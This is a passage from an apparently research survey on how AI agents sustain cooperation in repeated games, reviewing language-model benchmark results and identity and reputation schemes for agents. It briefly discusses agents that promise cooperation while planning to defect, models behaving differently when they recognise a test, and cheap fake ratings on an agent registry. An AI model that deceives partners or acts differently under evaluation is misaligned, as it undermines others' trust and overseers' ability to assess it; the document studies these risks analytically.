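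Punishment made outcomes worse in the coin game. An agent that aimed for equality followed a convention in which the less favoured player takes some coins alone. An agent that maximised the total payoff treated this as defection and retaliated. Such misunderstandings do more damage when agents punish departures from their own conventions more reliably.

Stastny and colleagues therefore gave agents several acceptable standards. Each agent first checks whether its partner is following a different standard on its list. If so, the agent picks again at random from the list. It punishes only behaviour that fits none of the standards. In the asymmetric format game, coordination failed only when the two agents' lists had no standard in common. If both accept the same two standards and pick at random each round until they match, they waste one round on average.

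However, a stubborn agent can exploit a flexible one. In the symmetric format game, two flexible agents average about 3 each over a long relationship. When a flexible agent meets a stubborn one, it gives way and gets 2, while the stubborn agent gets 4. Two stubborn agents with opposite conventions get 1 each. A developer therefore does better with a stubborn agent whenever more than half of its potential partners are flexible. If this incentive leads developers to make half of all agents stubborn, a quarter of meetings are between two stubborn agents, and the average payoff falls from 3 to 2.5.

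These experiments also made coordination easier than it would be in practice. Each agent knew the other's payoffs exactly, whereas a real firm may gain by misrepresenting what an agreement is worth to it. The lists of standards were short, and a person had written them.

### Messages and shared norms

Agents that can talk before they play might settle such questions directly. In *Playing Against the Machine*, Anwar and Georgalos (2026) tested how messages affect cooperation between people and an AI model. Of their 234 human subjects, 180 played against OpenAI's language model GPT-5.2 and 54 played against each other. No two AI agents played together. Players also always saw each other's actions, so the experiment does not test how communication works when monitoring is poor.

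The subjects played seven repeated prisoner's dilemmas with a 0.8 chance of another round. Mutual cooperation paid 30 points each, mutual defection 17, and a lone defector got 37 while the lone cooperator got nothing. Cooperation is possible here at a δ of 0.35 and risk-dominant at about 0.65. The shares of rounds in which both players cooperated were:

| Partner | When they could chat | Both cooperated |
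|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Never | 45 per cent |
| GPT-5.2 | Before the first round | 81 per cent |
| GPT-5.2 | Before every round | 83 per cent |
| Another person | Before every round | 69 per cent |

A single conversation at the start produced almost all of the improvement. With GPT-5.2, the difference between the two kinds of chat was not statistically significant.

People's low expectations of the model seem to explain the low figure without chat. GPT-5.2 opened with cooperation in at least 98 per cent of those games, but only 50 to 65 per cent of people did. When cooperation broke down, the person had almost always defected first. With these payoffs, someone choosing between grim trigger and permanent defection should cooperate if the chance that the partner will reciprocate is at least about 27 per cent. GPT-5.2 would nearly always have reciprocated, so people lost money by underestimating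 how likely it was to cooperate. With chat, people opened with cooperation more often, while the model's rate barely changed.

Two features of the design could have affected these results. The subjects who could chat with GPT-5.2 were in Lancaster, while those who could not, and those who played other people, were in Birmingham. Human pairs had 40 seconds to chat, while people who chatted with the model before every round had 120. Anwar and Georgalos don't expect the difference in location to matter, but both of the large differences in the table are between subjects in different locations.

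The comparison with human pairs is particularly fragile. For the first version of the study, from March 2026, Anwar and Georgalos had no human pairs of their own and used data from an earlier experiment by Dvorak and Fehrler. Those pairs had come to cooperate almost always, so Anwar and Georgalos concluded that people trusted the AI less than they trusted each other. The result reversed when they later added their own human pairs, who cooperated less than people did with the AI.

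Dvorak and Fehrler did vary monitoring, but they studied only people. According to Anwar and Georgalos, a conversation before play raised cooperation by 53 percentage points when players could see each other's actions. When players could not see them, talking in every round helped further because they could clear up what had happened. AI agents that receive noisy reports about each other might also benefit from talking in every round, if they communicate honestly.

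People may also treat different kinds of algorithm differently. In *Human and Algorithmic Cooperation* (Blonski, Eibelshäuser and colleagues, 2024), people played repeated dilemmas online against algorithms that either imitated people or maximised profit. The theoretical threshold for cooperation predicted people's choices better when the algorithm maximised profit. A truthful description of how an agent works could therefore matter as much as a promise to cooperate.

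An AI agent that plans to defect always has as much reason to promise cooperation as an honest one, since it averages 3 − 2δ if its partner believes the promise and 1 if not. Promises can help agents that are willing to reciprocate find each other, but they can't screen out those that plan to defect. At δ = 0.9, this may not matter much, because cooperating is worthwhile for the listener even if only one in nine promises is sincere. At δ = 0.6, two-thirds of promises would have to be sincere.

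In the format game, messages are useful only if they do more than state a preference, because both agents would like to announce that they will insist. They could each commit to a secret random number, reveal both numbers, and let the sum decide the format. Neither agent then controls the result, and the loser still prefers to accept it, because it gets 2 by complying and 1 by refusing. This doesn't settle the asymmetric game, where the firm that prefers the equal outcome may object to choosing at random.

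Developers could also agree on a norm before they train their agents. To prevent the failures described here, the norm would have to specify how to open, how to divide gains and how long to punish. A general commitment to cooperate would not be enough, because one agent might still punish for two rounds while another plays grim trigger. Developers also cannot assume that agents that learn to cooperate in one kind of interaction will cooperate in another. In *Equilibrium selection in similar repeated games*, Duffy and Fehr (2017) had people play a repeated stag hunt, in which cooperating is the best reply to a partner that cooperates, and a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Groups that had learned to play the stag hunt efficiently did not carry this over to the prisoner's dilemma, even though cooperation could have been an equilibrium there too.

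## How language-model agents behave in repeated games

A language model can play a repeated game without practising it, because it can read the rules and its training text describes reciprocity and retaliation. It might therefore avoid the drift into lasting defection seen in learners that start from scratch. The CoopEval benchmark by Tewolde and colleagues tests this by running the same models on the same games under several arrangements for sustaining cooperation.

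### Six models in four dilemmas

Tewolde and colleagues tested six models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. They told each model to maximise its own points, gave the actions neutral labels and tried every combination of models. The games included the running example and the trust game, in which one player invests and the other shares or keeps the proceeds.

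The third was a public goods game. Each of three players either keeps 1 point or puts it into a pool, which grows by half before the players split it equally. Each gets 1.5 if all contribute and 1 if nobody does, but a player that keeps its point while the other two contribute gets 2.

In the fourth, the traveller's dilemma, two sellers each name a price from $2 to $5. If the prices match, each seller gets that amount. Otherwise the cheaper seller gets the lower price plus $2, and the other gets the lower price minus $2. If both name $5, each gets $5, but a seller that undercuts the other by $1 gets $6. Undercutting by $1 is also profitable when both name $4 or $3, so rational sellers who meet only once both name $2.

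In the repeated games, the prompt gave a 0.8 chance of another round and listed the last three rounds. Some models kept the same partner throughout. Others met a random partner each round and saw that partner's recent record and, in some cases, the records of the partner's earlier partners. For comparison, models also played single rounds with a mediator, which can act for agents that delegate to it, or with contracts, which attach payments to actions.

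The table rescales the payoffs so that 0 is what players get if everyone defects and 1 is what they get if everyone cooperates.

| | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveller's dilemma | Trust game | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Single round** | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| **Fixed partner** | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.59 |
| **Changing partners, basic record** | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.32 |
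| **Changing partners, fuller record** | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.23 |
| **Mediator** | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| **Contract** | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.80 |

In a single round, every model except GPT-4o defected almost all the time. This included models without reasoning, although earlier studies had concluded that reasoning makes models less cooperative.

A fixed partner helped a great deal in some games and much less in others, and these differences do not follow the thresholds for δ. Grim trigger needs a δ of 0.25 in the traveller's dilemma, 0.5 in the prisoner's dilemma and the public goods game, and 0.625 in the trust game. The models did best in the trust game, which has the highest threshold, and poorly in the traveller's dilemma, which has the lowest.

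Much of the failure to cooperate began in the first round. In the traveller's dilemma and the public goods game, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o and Qwen often defected before any partner had done so. This looks like a failure of equilibrium selection, since a discount factor of 0.8 is high enough to sustain cooperation in all four games. Tewolde and colleagues suspect that models handle the prisoner's dilemma better because it is simple or appears so often in training text.

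### Changing partners

All six models averaged less with changing partners than with a fixed one. Theory does not explain this difference, because the continuation probability was the same and Tewolde and colleagues prove that full cooperation can be an equilibrium under either kind of record, if the record is long enough and the players patient enough. With the basic record, however, they prove only that it is a Nash equilibrium, so the threats that sustain it may not be credible.

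Tewolde and colleagues also had the models play a stag hunt, where cooperating is the best reply to a cooperator and mutual cooperation pays 5. In a single round, the models averaged only 3.67, and GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 regularly missed the better equilibrium. With a new partner each round, the average rose to 4.96 with the basic record and 4.89 with the fuller one. Repeated play with strangers therefore solved a pure coordination problem almost completely, but it failed in the games where an agent gains by defecting against a cooperator. The failure in those games wasn't simply due to confusion about having a new partner each round.

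How the models used the records may explain part of this failure. When a partner had defected in the previous round, they defected against it 80 to 100 per cent of the time. As in Feldman and Chuang's model, punishing a cheat damages the punisher's own record, so defection can spread through the population much as it does in contagion. The models also cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no record. On a platform with free identities, this would give agents a reason to drop even a good record, whereas dues give them a reason to keep it. But partners lacked a record only in the first round, so the difference may reflect a decline in cooperation as play went on.

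The fuller record lowered the average from 0.32 to 0.23, even though it should have helped, because it can show whether a past defection was a justified punishment. Tewolde and colleagues suggest that the extra information, or the way they worded it, did more harm than good. The evidence for this is thin, because they ran each combination only three times and more than half of the total gap comes from the trust game. In the prisoner's dilemma, the basic record did better in three of the five combinations of record length and continuation probability they tried, and the fuller record did better in the other two.

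### When better-scoring models spread

Tewolde and colleagues also used replicator dynamics to simulate users switching to whichever models score best. All six models started with equal shares of the population. Over 1,000 steps, a model's share grew if it earned more than the average against the current population and shrank if it earned less. The average score rose from 0.59 to 0.99 with a fixed partner, but fell from 0.07 to 0.02 without any arrangement to support cooperation.

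Models that reciprocate do well with each other and lose little to a defector, so once there are enough of them, they spread. This result is encouraging for firms that choose agents for long relationships with known partners, but it doesn't show that reciprocating models would spread in open networks.

The outcome depends on the starting mix of strategies. In the running example with δ = 0.8, grim trigger earns more than permanent defection only if more than a quarter of the population plays it. Most of the six models could reciprocate from the start. If nine in ten agents had always defected, the same process would have eliminated the reciprocators.

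The population was also closed, so no developer could enter a new agent built to exploit the six models or retrain a model that was losing. Every pair stayed together and remembered its last three rounds, which agents on an open network may be unable to do. Tewolde and colleagues did not run the simulation for changing partners, because that setting doesn't produce payoffs from separate pairings that the simulation could use.

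Selection may also have made cooperation easier by reducing the variety of agents. In the traveller's dilemma with a fixed partner, the average payoff rose from 3.08 to the full 5. Gemini 3 Flash with reasoning was the only model that averaged 5 against the final population, while Qwen averaged 2.67. When a population converges on one or two models, agents no longer have to cooperate with a variety of separately trained agents.

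### Do models respond to the length of the game?

An agent that understands repeated games should become less willing to cooperate as the chance of another round falls. Tewolde and colleagues varied this chance in the prisoner's dilemma, where mutual cooperation pays 2 and mutual defection 1:

| Chance of another round | Fixed partner | Changing partners, basic record | Changing partners, fuller record |
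|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.86 | 1.54 | 1.47 |
| 0.8 | 1.77 | 1.41 | 1.36 |
| 0.9 | 1.84 | 1.32 | 1.41 |

Payoffs with a fixed partner barely changed. This is a weak test, though, because all three values in the table exceed the thresholds at which cooperation becomes possible (1/2) and risk-dominant (2/3), so a model that applied the theory perfectly could cooperate at all of them.

With changing partners, payoffs were somewhat higher when the game was less likely to continue. Tewolde and colleagues call this counterintuitive, but their scoring may explain part of it. They always ran 15 rounds and weighted each round by the chance of reaching it. The first round therefore counts for about 30 per cent of the score at a continuation probability of 0.7, but only about 13 per cent at 0.9. If the models behaved identically at both probabilities, earning 1.8 in the first round and 1.3 in every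 later one, their weighted average would still be higher at 0.7 (1.45) than at 0.9 (1.36).

The length of the record made little difference with a fixed partner either. According to Tewolde and colleagues, *Nicer than Humans* (Fontana, Pierri and Aiello, 2025) had found the same in earlier models, which retaliated less and forgave more than people do.

Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026), in *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, tested a wider range of horizons, with the chance of another round ranging from 0.5 to 0.99. They asked each model what it would do in the first round and after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round, asking each question 50 times. The answers describe a whole strategy, so the researchers could calculate how it would fare against any opponent. The payoffs were 3 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection, 5 for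 lone defection and 0 for lone cooperation, which again gives grim trigger a threshold of 1/2.

Tewolde and colleagues cite this study as further evidence that models ignore the continuation probability, but its results are more mixed:

| Model | Response as another round became less likely |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | None |
| Llama 3.3 70B | None |
| GPT-4o | Changed, but in no consistent direction |
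| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Cooperated less in the first round and after mutual cooperation |
| GPT-5 | Cooperated less after exploiting its partner and after mutual defection |

Llama played grim trigger at every value of the horizon, and grim trigger is an equilibrium throughout this range. Gemini and GPT-5 adjusted to the horizon in the direction that theory predicts, but neither had an equilibrium strategy at any of these values.

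Claude's strategy was not an equilibrium either. It cooperated unless its partner had just exploited it, and it returned to cooperation after a single round of mutual defection. A partner that always defects against this strategy alternates between payoffs of 5 and 1, starting with 5. Without discounting, that averages 3, the same as cooperating, but with any discounting it is worth more than cooperating because the 5 comes first. At a continuation probability of 0.5, the defector's discounted average is 3.67. One round of punishment is too little for the same reason as in the running example.

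The models responded more clearly to how much payoff they gave up by cooperating. When Pal and colleagues raised that amount in steps, most of the models cooperated less, though the decline was not always steady. Claude kept the same strategy until the amount it gave up equalled its partner's gain.

Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, entered language models in prisoner's dilemma tournaments alongside classic strategies such as tit-for-tat, with a 10, 25 or 75 per cent chance that a match would end after each round. At 75 per cent, the theory rules out cooperation, because δ is 0.25 and grim trigger needs at least 0.5 with their payoffs. They report that models behaved differently under different horizons and often mentioned the horizon when explaining their moves. However, they ran each tournament only once, with small models, most of them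 already old.

A model can also mention the horizon and still reason badly about it. In one match with a 25 per cent chance of ending each round, a Gemini model defected in the fourth round. Its stated reasoning was that the game might end soon and that its opponent, which had cooperated once and defected twice, seemed likely to defect again. The opponent was playing a forgiving version of tit-for-tat, which opens with cooperation and defects only in reply to a defection. Gemini's own defections had therefore provoked both of the opponent's, and at that continuation probability Gemini would have earned more by returning to cooperation.

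### Known endings and anonymous groups

If both players know which round is last, backward induction leads to defection throughout. Pal and colleagues had their five models play ten rounds against each other and against themselves, for 15 pairings. When the prompt said that the game would last *at least* ten rounds, all five models cooperated in every round. When it said *exactly* ten, four of them still did, while GPT-5 cooperated until the last round of each of its games and then defected.

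Defecting in the last round earns more points whatever the partner does, so trust cannot explain why the other four models cooperated to the end. They may have overlooked the advantage of defecting, or they may not have been trying to maximise their points.

People who play many finitely repeated games usually cooperate at first and defect near the end of each game, and they start defecting earlier as they play more games. *SODE* (Jung, Oh and colleagues, 2026) looked for the same pattern in groups of five agents that all ran on the same model. It tested five small open-weight models, with 7 to 12 billion parameters. In each episode, every pair of agents played exactly ten rounds, and the prompt told them so. The agents could see what had happened in earlier episodes but not who had done it, so they could not recognise old partners.

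Cooperation broke down, but often differently than it does among humans. Some agents defected at random early on, and others switched back and forth between cooperating and defecting. The round of the first defection was therefore a poor indicator of whether agents had learned to reason backwards from the end of the game. This makes such agents harder to predict from the theory, because their cooperation can fail well before the last round and for no strategic reason.

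Jung and colleagues then instructed two of the five agents to keep cooperating, forgive occasional defections and not exploit the final rounds. Under the theory of Kreps and colleagues, such partners should lead self-interested agents to cooperate for longer. The other agents' cooperation rate rose as predicted, by about 9 percentage points, when they ran on reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. It fell by about 10 points when they ran on ordinary instruction-tuned models.

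The two kinds of model also differed in whether they punished defection. Jung and colleagues had them play 30 rounds against programs that either sustained cooperation generously or tried to extract an unequal share. Qwen3-8B, a reasoning model, cooperated 53 percentage points more often with the generous programs than with the extortionate ones. Llama 3.1 8B cooperated 12 points less often with the generous programs, and it became more cooperative after a partner exploited it. Folk theorems rely on the threat of punishment to sustain cooperation, but a partner loses nothing by defecting against an agent that rewards defection.

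Qwen's written reasoning ignored how its own move would affect its partner's later moves, the same mistake that leads independent learners to defect. It assumed that its partner would cooperate with some fixed probability, calculated that defecting would score higher in that round, and defected. Jung and colleagues added a reminder that the best choice for one round may not give the highest total. The gap between Qwen's cooperation with generous partners and with extortionate ones then grew from 53 to 80 points. The reminder made almost no difference to Llama.

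In single rounds against strangers, the models did respond to a simple public score. Reasoning models cooperated 53 percentage points more often with high-scoring strangers than with low-scoring ones, and instruction-tuned models 37 points more often. Reasoning models also cooperated 12 points more often when told in the prompt that future partners would see their choice. A single score may be easier for a model to use than the lists of past rounds in CoopEval, but this is only a guess because the two experiments used very different models.

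### How much toy games can show

All of these experiments use small artificial games, and agents could behave differently in real transactions for several reasons. One is that the prisoner's dilemma and its best-known strategies appear often in the text that models learn from, so a model may repeat a famous answer instead of working out what serves its goal. Neutral labels help only a little, because a model can still recognise the game from its payoffs. Payne and Alloui-Cros argue that memorised strategies are of limited use against other language models and when the ending is uncertain. They may be right about which strategies win, but a model can still open with tit-for-tat because it has memorised it.

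The wording of the prompt also affects how models play. Pal and colleagues changed the models' strategies almost completely by adding single sentences to their prompt. Claude, GPT-4o and Gemini almost always defected when told to maximise their own points, while all five models cooperated and readily forgave when told to think about fair outcomes. Yet the models in CoopEval were also told to maximise their own points, and they cooperated most of the time in the prisoner's dilemma with a fixed partner. Any of several differences between the studies could have mattered. Most of the models in CoopEval were newer, and most could reason before answering, whereas Pal and colleagues asked for a single letter without explanation. CoopEval also gave the models the probability of another round, while in this test Pal and colleagues said only that play would last several rounds.

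Cooperation can also come from poor strategy rather than goodwill. GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in most of the single-round games, but Tewolde and colleagues found cases in which it recognised that one action was always better and still randomised to stay unpredictable. Such cooperation would disappear as models became more competent, so it is no evidence that later agents will be safe.

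Finally, a model may behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested, and a prompt that offers points for choosing between two labelled actions is easy to recognise as a test.

An alternative is to measure the properties of agents that affect cooperation, rather than cooperation itself. Candidates include how heavily an agent discounts the future, whether it keeps commitments at a cost to itself, how well it judges others' trustworthiness, and how easily others can exploit it. Researchers would have to find out how each property changes the outcome when agents interact, and then measure how strongly a given agent shows it. They could test one property in many different tasks, including some that look like ordinary work, so that the result didn't depend on one game or one wording.

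Some of the results above already come close to this. For example, the strategies that Pal and colleagues elicited show how exploitable a model is. Against a permanent defector, Claude's strategy would average a payoff of 0.5 per round, when always defecting would earn it 1. The main risk of the approach is that researchers may define a property badly or omit one that matters. They would still need complete games to check whether agents with the measured properties interact as predicted.

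The objections weaken the absolute figures most. The average of 0.59 with a fixed partner comes from six models and one set of prompts, and adding a sentence to the prompt could raise or lower it a lot.

Comparisons within one experiment are more reliable. In CoopEval, moving from fixed to changing partners lowered the average payoff in all four dilemmas, although the models, the payoff rules and most of the wording stayed the same. The models' familiarity with famous tournaments might explain part of the gap, because those tournaments kept pairs together for a whole match. A tendency to act cooperatively when tested is a less likely explanation, because the same models defected almost every time in single-round games.

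The effect of wording also stands, because the objection is itself an experimental result. If one sentence from a principal can turn a reciprocating agent into one that always defects, a partner learns little from knowing which model the agent runs on. The partner would also need to know the agent's instructions or have leverage over the principal who wrote them.

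## Tying agents to lasting identities

A lasting identity can give partners that leverage. If everything firm A's agents do goes on one record, and firm A can't drop the record, the firm loses business whenever one of its agents cheats, whatever instructions it gave them. For this to work, an identity needs four properties, and each repairs a different failure:

| Property | Failure it repairs |
|---|---|
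| It persists across instances and resets | An instance that stops after one exchange has no future to protect |
| Replacing it is costly or impossible | A cheat returns as a newcomer |
| It shows which agents share a principal | A customer that drops one of firm A's accounts unknowingly moves to another |
| It reveals a change of model | A good record describes a model that no longer makes the decisions |

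An identity can have some of these properties without the others. A cryptographic key, for example, can last for years, but an agent's operator can generate a new one in a fraction of a second. An identity also needs at least two parts, one for the principal and one for the model, because it must persist when the model changes and still show that the model has changed.

### Charging for a name

Friedman and Resnick's simplest remedy for free names is an entry fee. Suppose partners cooperate with every newcomer and defect forever against any account that has cheated. An agent that cheats gains 1 now. In the next round it pays the fee F for a new account, and partners cooperate with it again. The fee costs it δF in present value, so cheating doesn't pay if

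δF ≥ 1, or F ≥ 1/δ.

At δ = 0.9 the fee must be at least 1.11, and at δ = 0.6 at least 1.67. The same fee deters an agent that plans to cheat in every round, because each new account returns it to its starting position. But the fee only stops agents from escaping punishment by opening a new account. An agent whose δ is below 1/2 still cheats, because it would rather keep its old account and accept permanent defection. Honest newcomers are willing to pay the minimum fee at any δ of 1/2 or more, since cooperation is worth 1/(1 − δ) more to them than mutual defection.

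Unlike dues, an entry fee only transfers money between agents. Friedman and Resnick consider sharing the proceeds equally among all participants. If a tenth of the agents are new in each round, every agent receives a tenth of a fee per round, and one that stays for the expected ten rounds gets its money back. But an agent that knows it will stay for only one round gets back just a tenth. Others may stay after they have stopped trading to collect the payments.

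If the proceeds go elsewhere, the fee can shut out poor agents. In Friedman and Resnick's example, agents again play ten rounds on average, and money matters to rich agents only a hundredth as much as to poor ones. A fee of about 1.11 would deter poor agents from cheating, but deterring rich agents would take a fee of about 111. Poor agents gain only 10 in total from taking part, so the higher fee would keep them out. A fee of 10 would let them in but wouldn't deter rich agents. The same problem arises when agents handle orders of different sizes, because a fee that deters theft of the largest orders is too high for an agent that fills only small ones.

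A fee does have one practical advantage over a deposit that cheats forfeit, which is that nobody has to decide who cheated.

### One name per person

Friedman and Resnick's other remedy is an identifier that each person can get only once in each "arena", such as one marketplace or a group of related ones. An intermediary issues it without learning which identifier it has issued to whom. This relies on blind signatures, a cryptographic technique they compare to signing a sealed envelope that has carbon paper inside. Each participant starts with a pair of keys tied to its true identity: a private key that only it can sign with, and a public key that lets anyone check the signature. For firm A, the procedure would be:

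1. Firm A creates a new pair of keys, which will be its pseudonym.
2. It disguises the new public key by multiplying it by a random factor, signs the request with its true private key and sends it to the intermediary.
3. The intermediary checks the signature and makes sure that firm A has never had an identifier for this arena. It then signs the disguised key without being able to read it.
4. Firm A removes the random factor. What remains is the intermediary's valid signature on the undisguised public key.
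5. Firm A's agent shows partners this certificate and signs its messages with the pseudonym's private key. Partners can check both signatures, but nobody can trace the pseudonym to firm A.

Removing the factor works because of how the signatures are calculated. In the RSA system, the intermediary signs a number by raising it to a secret power and keeping the remainder after division by a public number. Real keys are hundreds of digits long, but in a toy version the public number could be 33, the secret power 7 and the public checking power 3. Firm A wants a signature on 5 and picks the random number 2. It sends 5 × 2³ = 40, which leaves a remainder of 7. The intermediary calculates 7⁷, which leaves a remainder of 28. Firm A divides by 2 and gets 14, the same signature the intermediary would have produced by signing 5 directly. Anyone can check the signature, because 14³ leaves a remainder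 of 5.

The intermediary could still guess who owns a pseudonym if it appeared on the market right after firm A's request, so Friedman and Resnick advise the firm to wait a random amount of time before using it.

Participants may still use ordinary free names, but partners defect against them, so honest agents choose the certificate. Partners then cooperate with certified newcomers from the start. The mild rule of punishing an offender for one round works again, and no agent, rich or poor, has to pay a fee high enough to deter cheating.

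With AI agents, the intermediary has to issue one certificate per principal rather than one per agent, or firm A could get a certificate for every copy it runs. If it does this correctly, a customer that drops firm A can't end up with it again by accident, and the threshold for δ returns to 1/2 however many copies the firm has. But a firm could get extra certificates by setting up subsidiaries or borrowing people's identities. Friedman and Resnick expect most people to be reluctant to lend a true identity, though a person with no plans to enter a market loses little by letting somebody else use their certificate for it.

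### IDs for instances and credentials for principals

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving an ID to each instance of an AI system, where an instance is roughly one chat session. The ID has one part for the system and one for the session, plus attributes such as safety documentation and a link to past incidents. If the developer changes or fine-tunes the underlying model, the system part changes, so partners can see they are dealing with a different model. When an instance creates others, their IDs link back to it, so investigators could trace a hundred agents making scam calls to the one that launched them.

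Partners also need to know that an ID is genuine. An attacker could alter it in transit, forge one in a deployer's name, or attach a real ID to the wrong instance. Chan and colleagues point to existing tools against each attack: encrypted connections, digital signatures, and standards that bind a signed statement to a particular piece of output.

These IDs are better at revealing a change of model than at preventing whitewashing. A user who opens a new session gets a new identifier, and the attributes Chan and colleagues tentatively suggest including don't identify the user. The researchers also acknowledge that a user can avoid the link to an earlier instance by manually copying its history into a new one. An instance's ID is therefore a poor basis for a reputation unless it can also be traced to someone who will still be around after the instance ends.

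*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) treats this as a separate function called identity binding, in which someone authenticates a legal identity, such as a person's or a company's, and links it to an agent or its actions. The link doesn't have to be public. If it is hidden, a court or platform that can uncover it can still hold a firm responsible for fraud, but trading partners that see only unconnected names can't punish the firm by refusing to deal with it. Partners can punish a firm in this way if it trades under a pseudonym and can't get a second one. But if nobody can identify the pseudonym's owner, the worst penalty is the loss of future trade, which doesn't deter a firm that is about to leave the market.

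Other proposals tie an agent's identity to both its operator and its software. *Binding Agent ID* (2025) describes a prototype that verifies the operator biometrically and treats the agent's program as part of its identity. Cryptographic proofs show that this program, and not a substitute, produced the results. *Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) combines this scheme with separate reputations for separate kinds of work, because older reputation systems were designed for stable identities and don't deal with operators replacing an agent's code. The evidence so far consists of simulations and measurements of how much computation the proofs need.

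Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the 'I' in AI?*, address the problem of an operator who builds up a good reputation and then secretly swaps the model. Their framework combines a fingerprint of the model, a record of the agent's performance over time, a cryptographic identifier and a signed, time-limited delegation from a human. Checking both the model and the agent's behaviour makes sense because each check has a weakness. A fingerprint changes with every update, even a harmless one, and if it covers only the program on the operator's side, it can miss a provider's changes to a hosted model. Behaviour shows what matters to partners, but slowly, as with the models Kang and colleagues compared.

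Ramil and colleagues reject central issuers of identifiers because operators can copy and retire agents at machine speed, across platforms that don't trust one another. They propose that agents create their own identifiers instead. This guarantees that each identifier is unique, but one person could still have a thousand of them. Any limit on that number would have to come from the human's delegation of authority to the agent, so somebody must still check who the human is.

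### What agents use now

Current technical standards mostly identify software. *AI Identity* (2026), a survey of the field, reports that standards developers have mainly responded to agents by treating them as workloads (running programs) rather than as users. Under a standard called SPIFFE, a workload can get a signed document that states its name within an organisation's systems. Ramil and colleagues point out that the document shows which machine or software container is running but not which model. The survey also describes AIMS, a scheme whose credentials name both the agent and the person or organisation that owns it, so that each action can be traced to a human principal.

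Agents most commonly connect to each other through Google's Agent-to-Agent protocol and to tools through Anthropic's Model Context Protocol. Both protocols specify how the parties communicate but leave each party to decide whether to trust the other.

How far anyone can impose a lasting identity depends on who governs the agents. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, a framework that the Gradient Institute prepared for Australia's industry department in August 2026, distinguishes three settings: one organisation controls all the agents, several organisations accept common rules, or agents meet on public infrastructure that nobody governs. In the running example, a data exchange with agreed rules could require each member to use a single identifier. On the open internet, firm B can refuse to deal with an unidentified agent, but it can't make firm A identify its agents to everybody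 else. The framework lists agent identity standards among the gaps that researchers and standards bodies still have to fill.

Blockchain standards are also at an early stage, although people already use some of them. Xia, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Toward Web 4.0* that only 2 of 13 Ethereum standards aimed directly at AI agents had reached final status.

### Evidence from a public registry

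ERC-8004, the standard for registering agents on blockchains, has been in use on Ethereum since 29 January 2026. Its identities persist but have none of the other three properties.

Xiong and colleagues collected every registration and rating on three blockchains from launch to 13 May 2026, along with the files that agents' owners had published, the transaction fees and payments made to agents. The data cover 173,473 registrations:

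| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Registered agents** | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| **Agents with a valid file that lists a service** | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| **Ratings** | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| **Ratings with no evidence of a payment or task** | 98.7% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| **Ratings from suspect reviewers** | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| **Median cost of a false rating** | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

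Most registered identities don't lead to a working agent. *The Web4 Agent Economy* (2026) found a similar gap between registration and use. In its data, BNB Smart Chain had 62 per cent of identities but 2 per cent of ratings, while Base had about 11 per cent of identities and 79 per cent of ratings.

The standard makes evidence of payment optional, so a rating without it may still be genuine. Xiong and colleagues therefore also checked whether reviewers on Base had ever sent the kind of payment that agents there usually receive. Only 6.2 per cent had, and those reviewers wrote 5.1 per cent of the ratings.

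The figures for suspect reviewers are less certain. Xiong and colleagues flagged reviewers whose accounts got their first money from the same source, directly or through other reviewers. This pattern could come from one person with many accounts, or from an exchange or platform that funds accounts for unrelated customers. A careful cheat could also avoid detection by funding each account from a different source. Other behaviour supports the suspicion for at least the largest groups, whose accounts went through long lists of agents and gave them the same scores and labels.

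The suspect reviewers' motives are less clear. Among agents that other reviewers had also rated, the suspect reviewers raised scores by a median of 11 points on Ethereum, lowered them by a median of 9 on BNB Smart Chain, and barely changed them on Base. Xiong and colleagues didn't study whether anyone lost money as a result.

Their calculations of how easily someone could manipulate a score don't depend on identifying who has done so. The registry summarizes an agent's ratings as a plain average, and a rating can be almost any number. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and a single rating of about −155,000 would have brought its average down to zero. Capping ratings at 100 doesn't help much, because most agents have so few ratings. With a cap, one extra perfect rating would still lift the median agent on each blockchain to an average of 90. The median agent on Base had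 received only $0.70 in payments, but that was still 259 times the cost of a false rating.

Xiong and colleagues recommend using the median rating, which one extreme value can't move far. But a controller with enough accounts could still outvote honest reviewers, and at Base's prices, 1,553 false ratings would cost about $4. Their most important recommendation for repeated-game incentives is therefore to limit each principal's influence instead of each account's, using verified identities or shared sources of funds. They also suggest making influence more expensive when more money depends on the score, but they haven't tested any of these changes.

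### Limiting losses without identifying anyone

A client can also protect itself without finding out who controls an account. *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) proposes a payment system in which each agent sets a dollar limit on how much it trusts each of the others. A payment goes through only if a chain of trust links with enough unused capacity connects the client to the provider. Suppose two honest agents each trust one of a cheat's accounts up to $10. Even if the cheat opens 10,000 more accounts that trust one another without limit, honest agents can lose at most $20, because every route to those accounts crosses the same two links.

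Each payment reserves capacity along its route, so several payments can't rely on the same trust at once. The capacity is released if the client is satisfied and permanently lost if the client complains, so false complaints could destroy trust between honest agents. The system limits this damage by capping the length of routes and letting clients use honest agents' trust only after they have paid honest providers. If a route can have at most four links, a malicious group can destroy at most three times what it has paid to honest agents.

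A new provider can buy its first trust with a nonrefundable fee. A fee of $50 buys $50 of trust, so stealing that amount only recovers the fee. Unlike a single entry fee for everybody, this lets providers that want small orders pay small fees. But providers also gain trust by serving clients well, so they may still be tempted to steal later, although the system limits the theft to the amount of trust they have gained.

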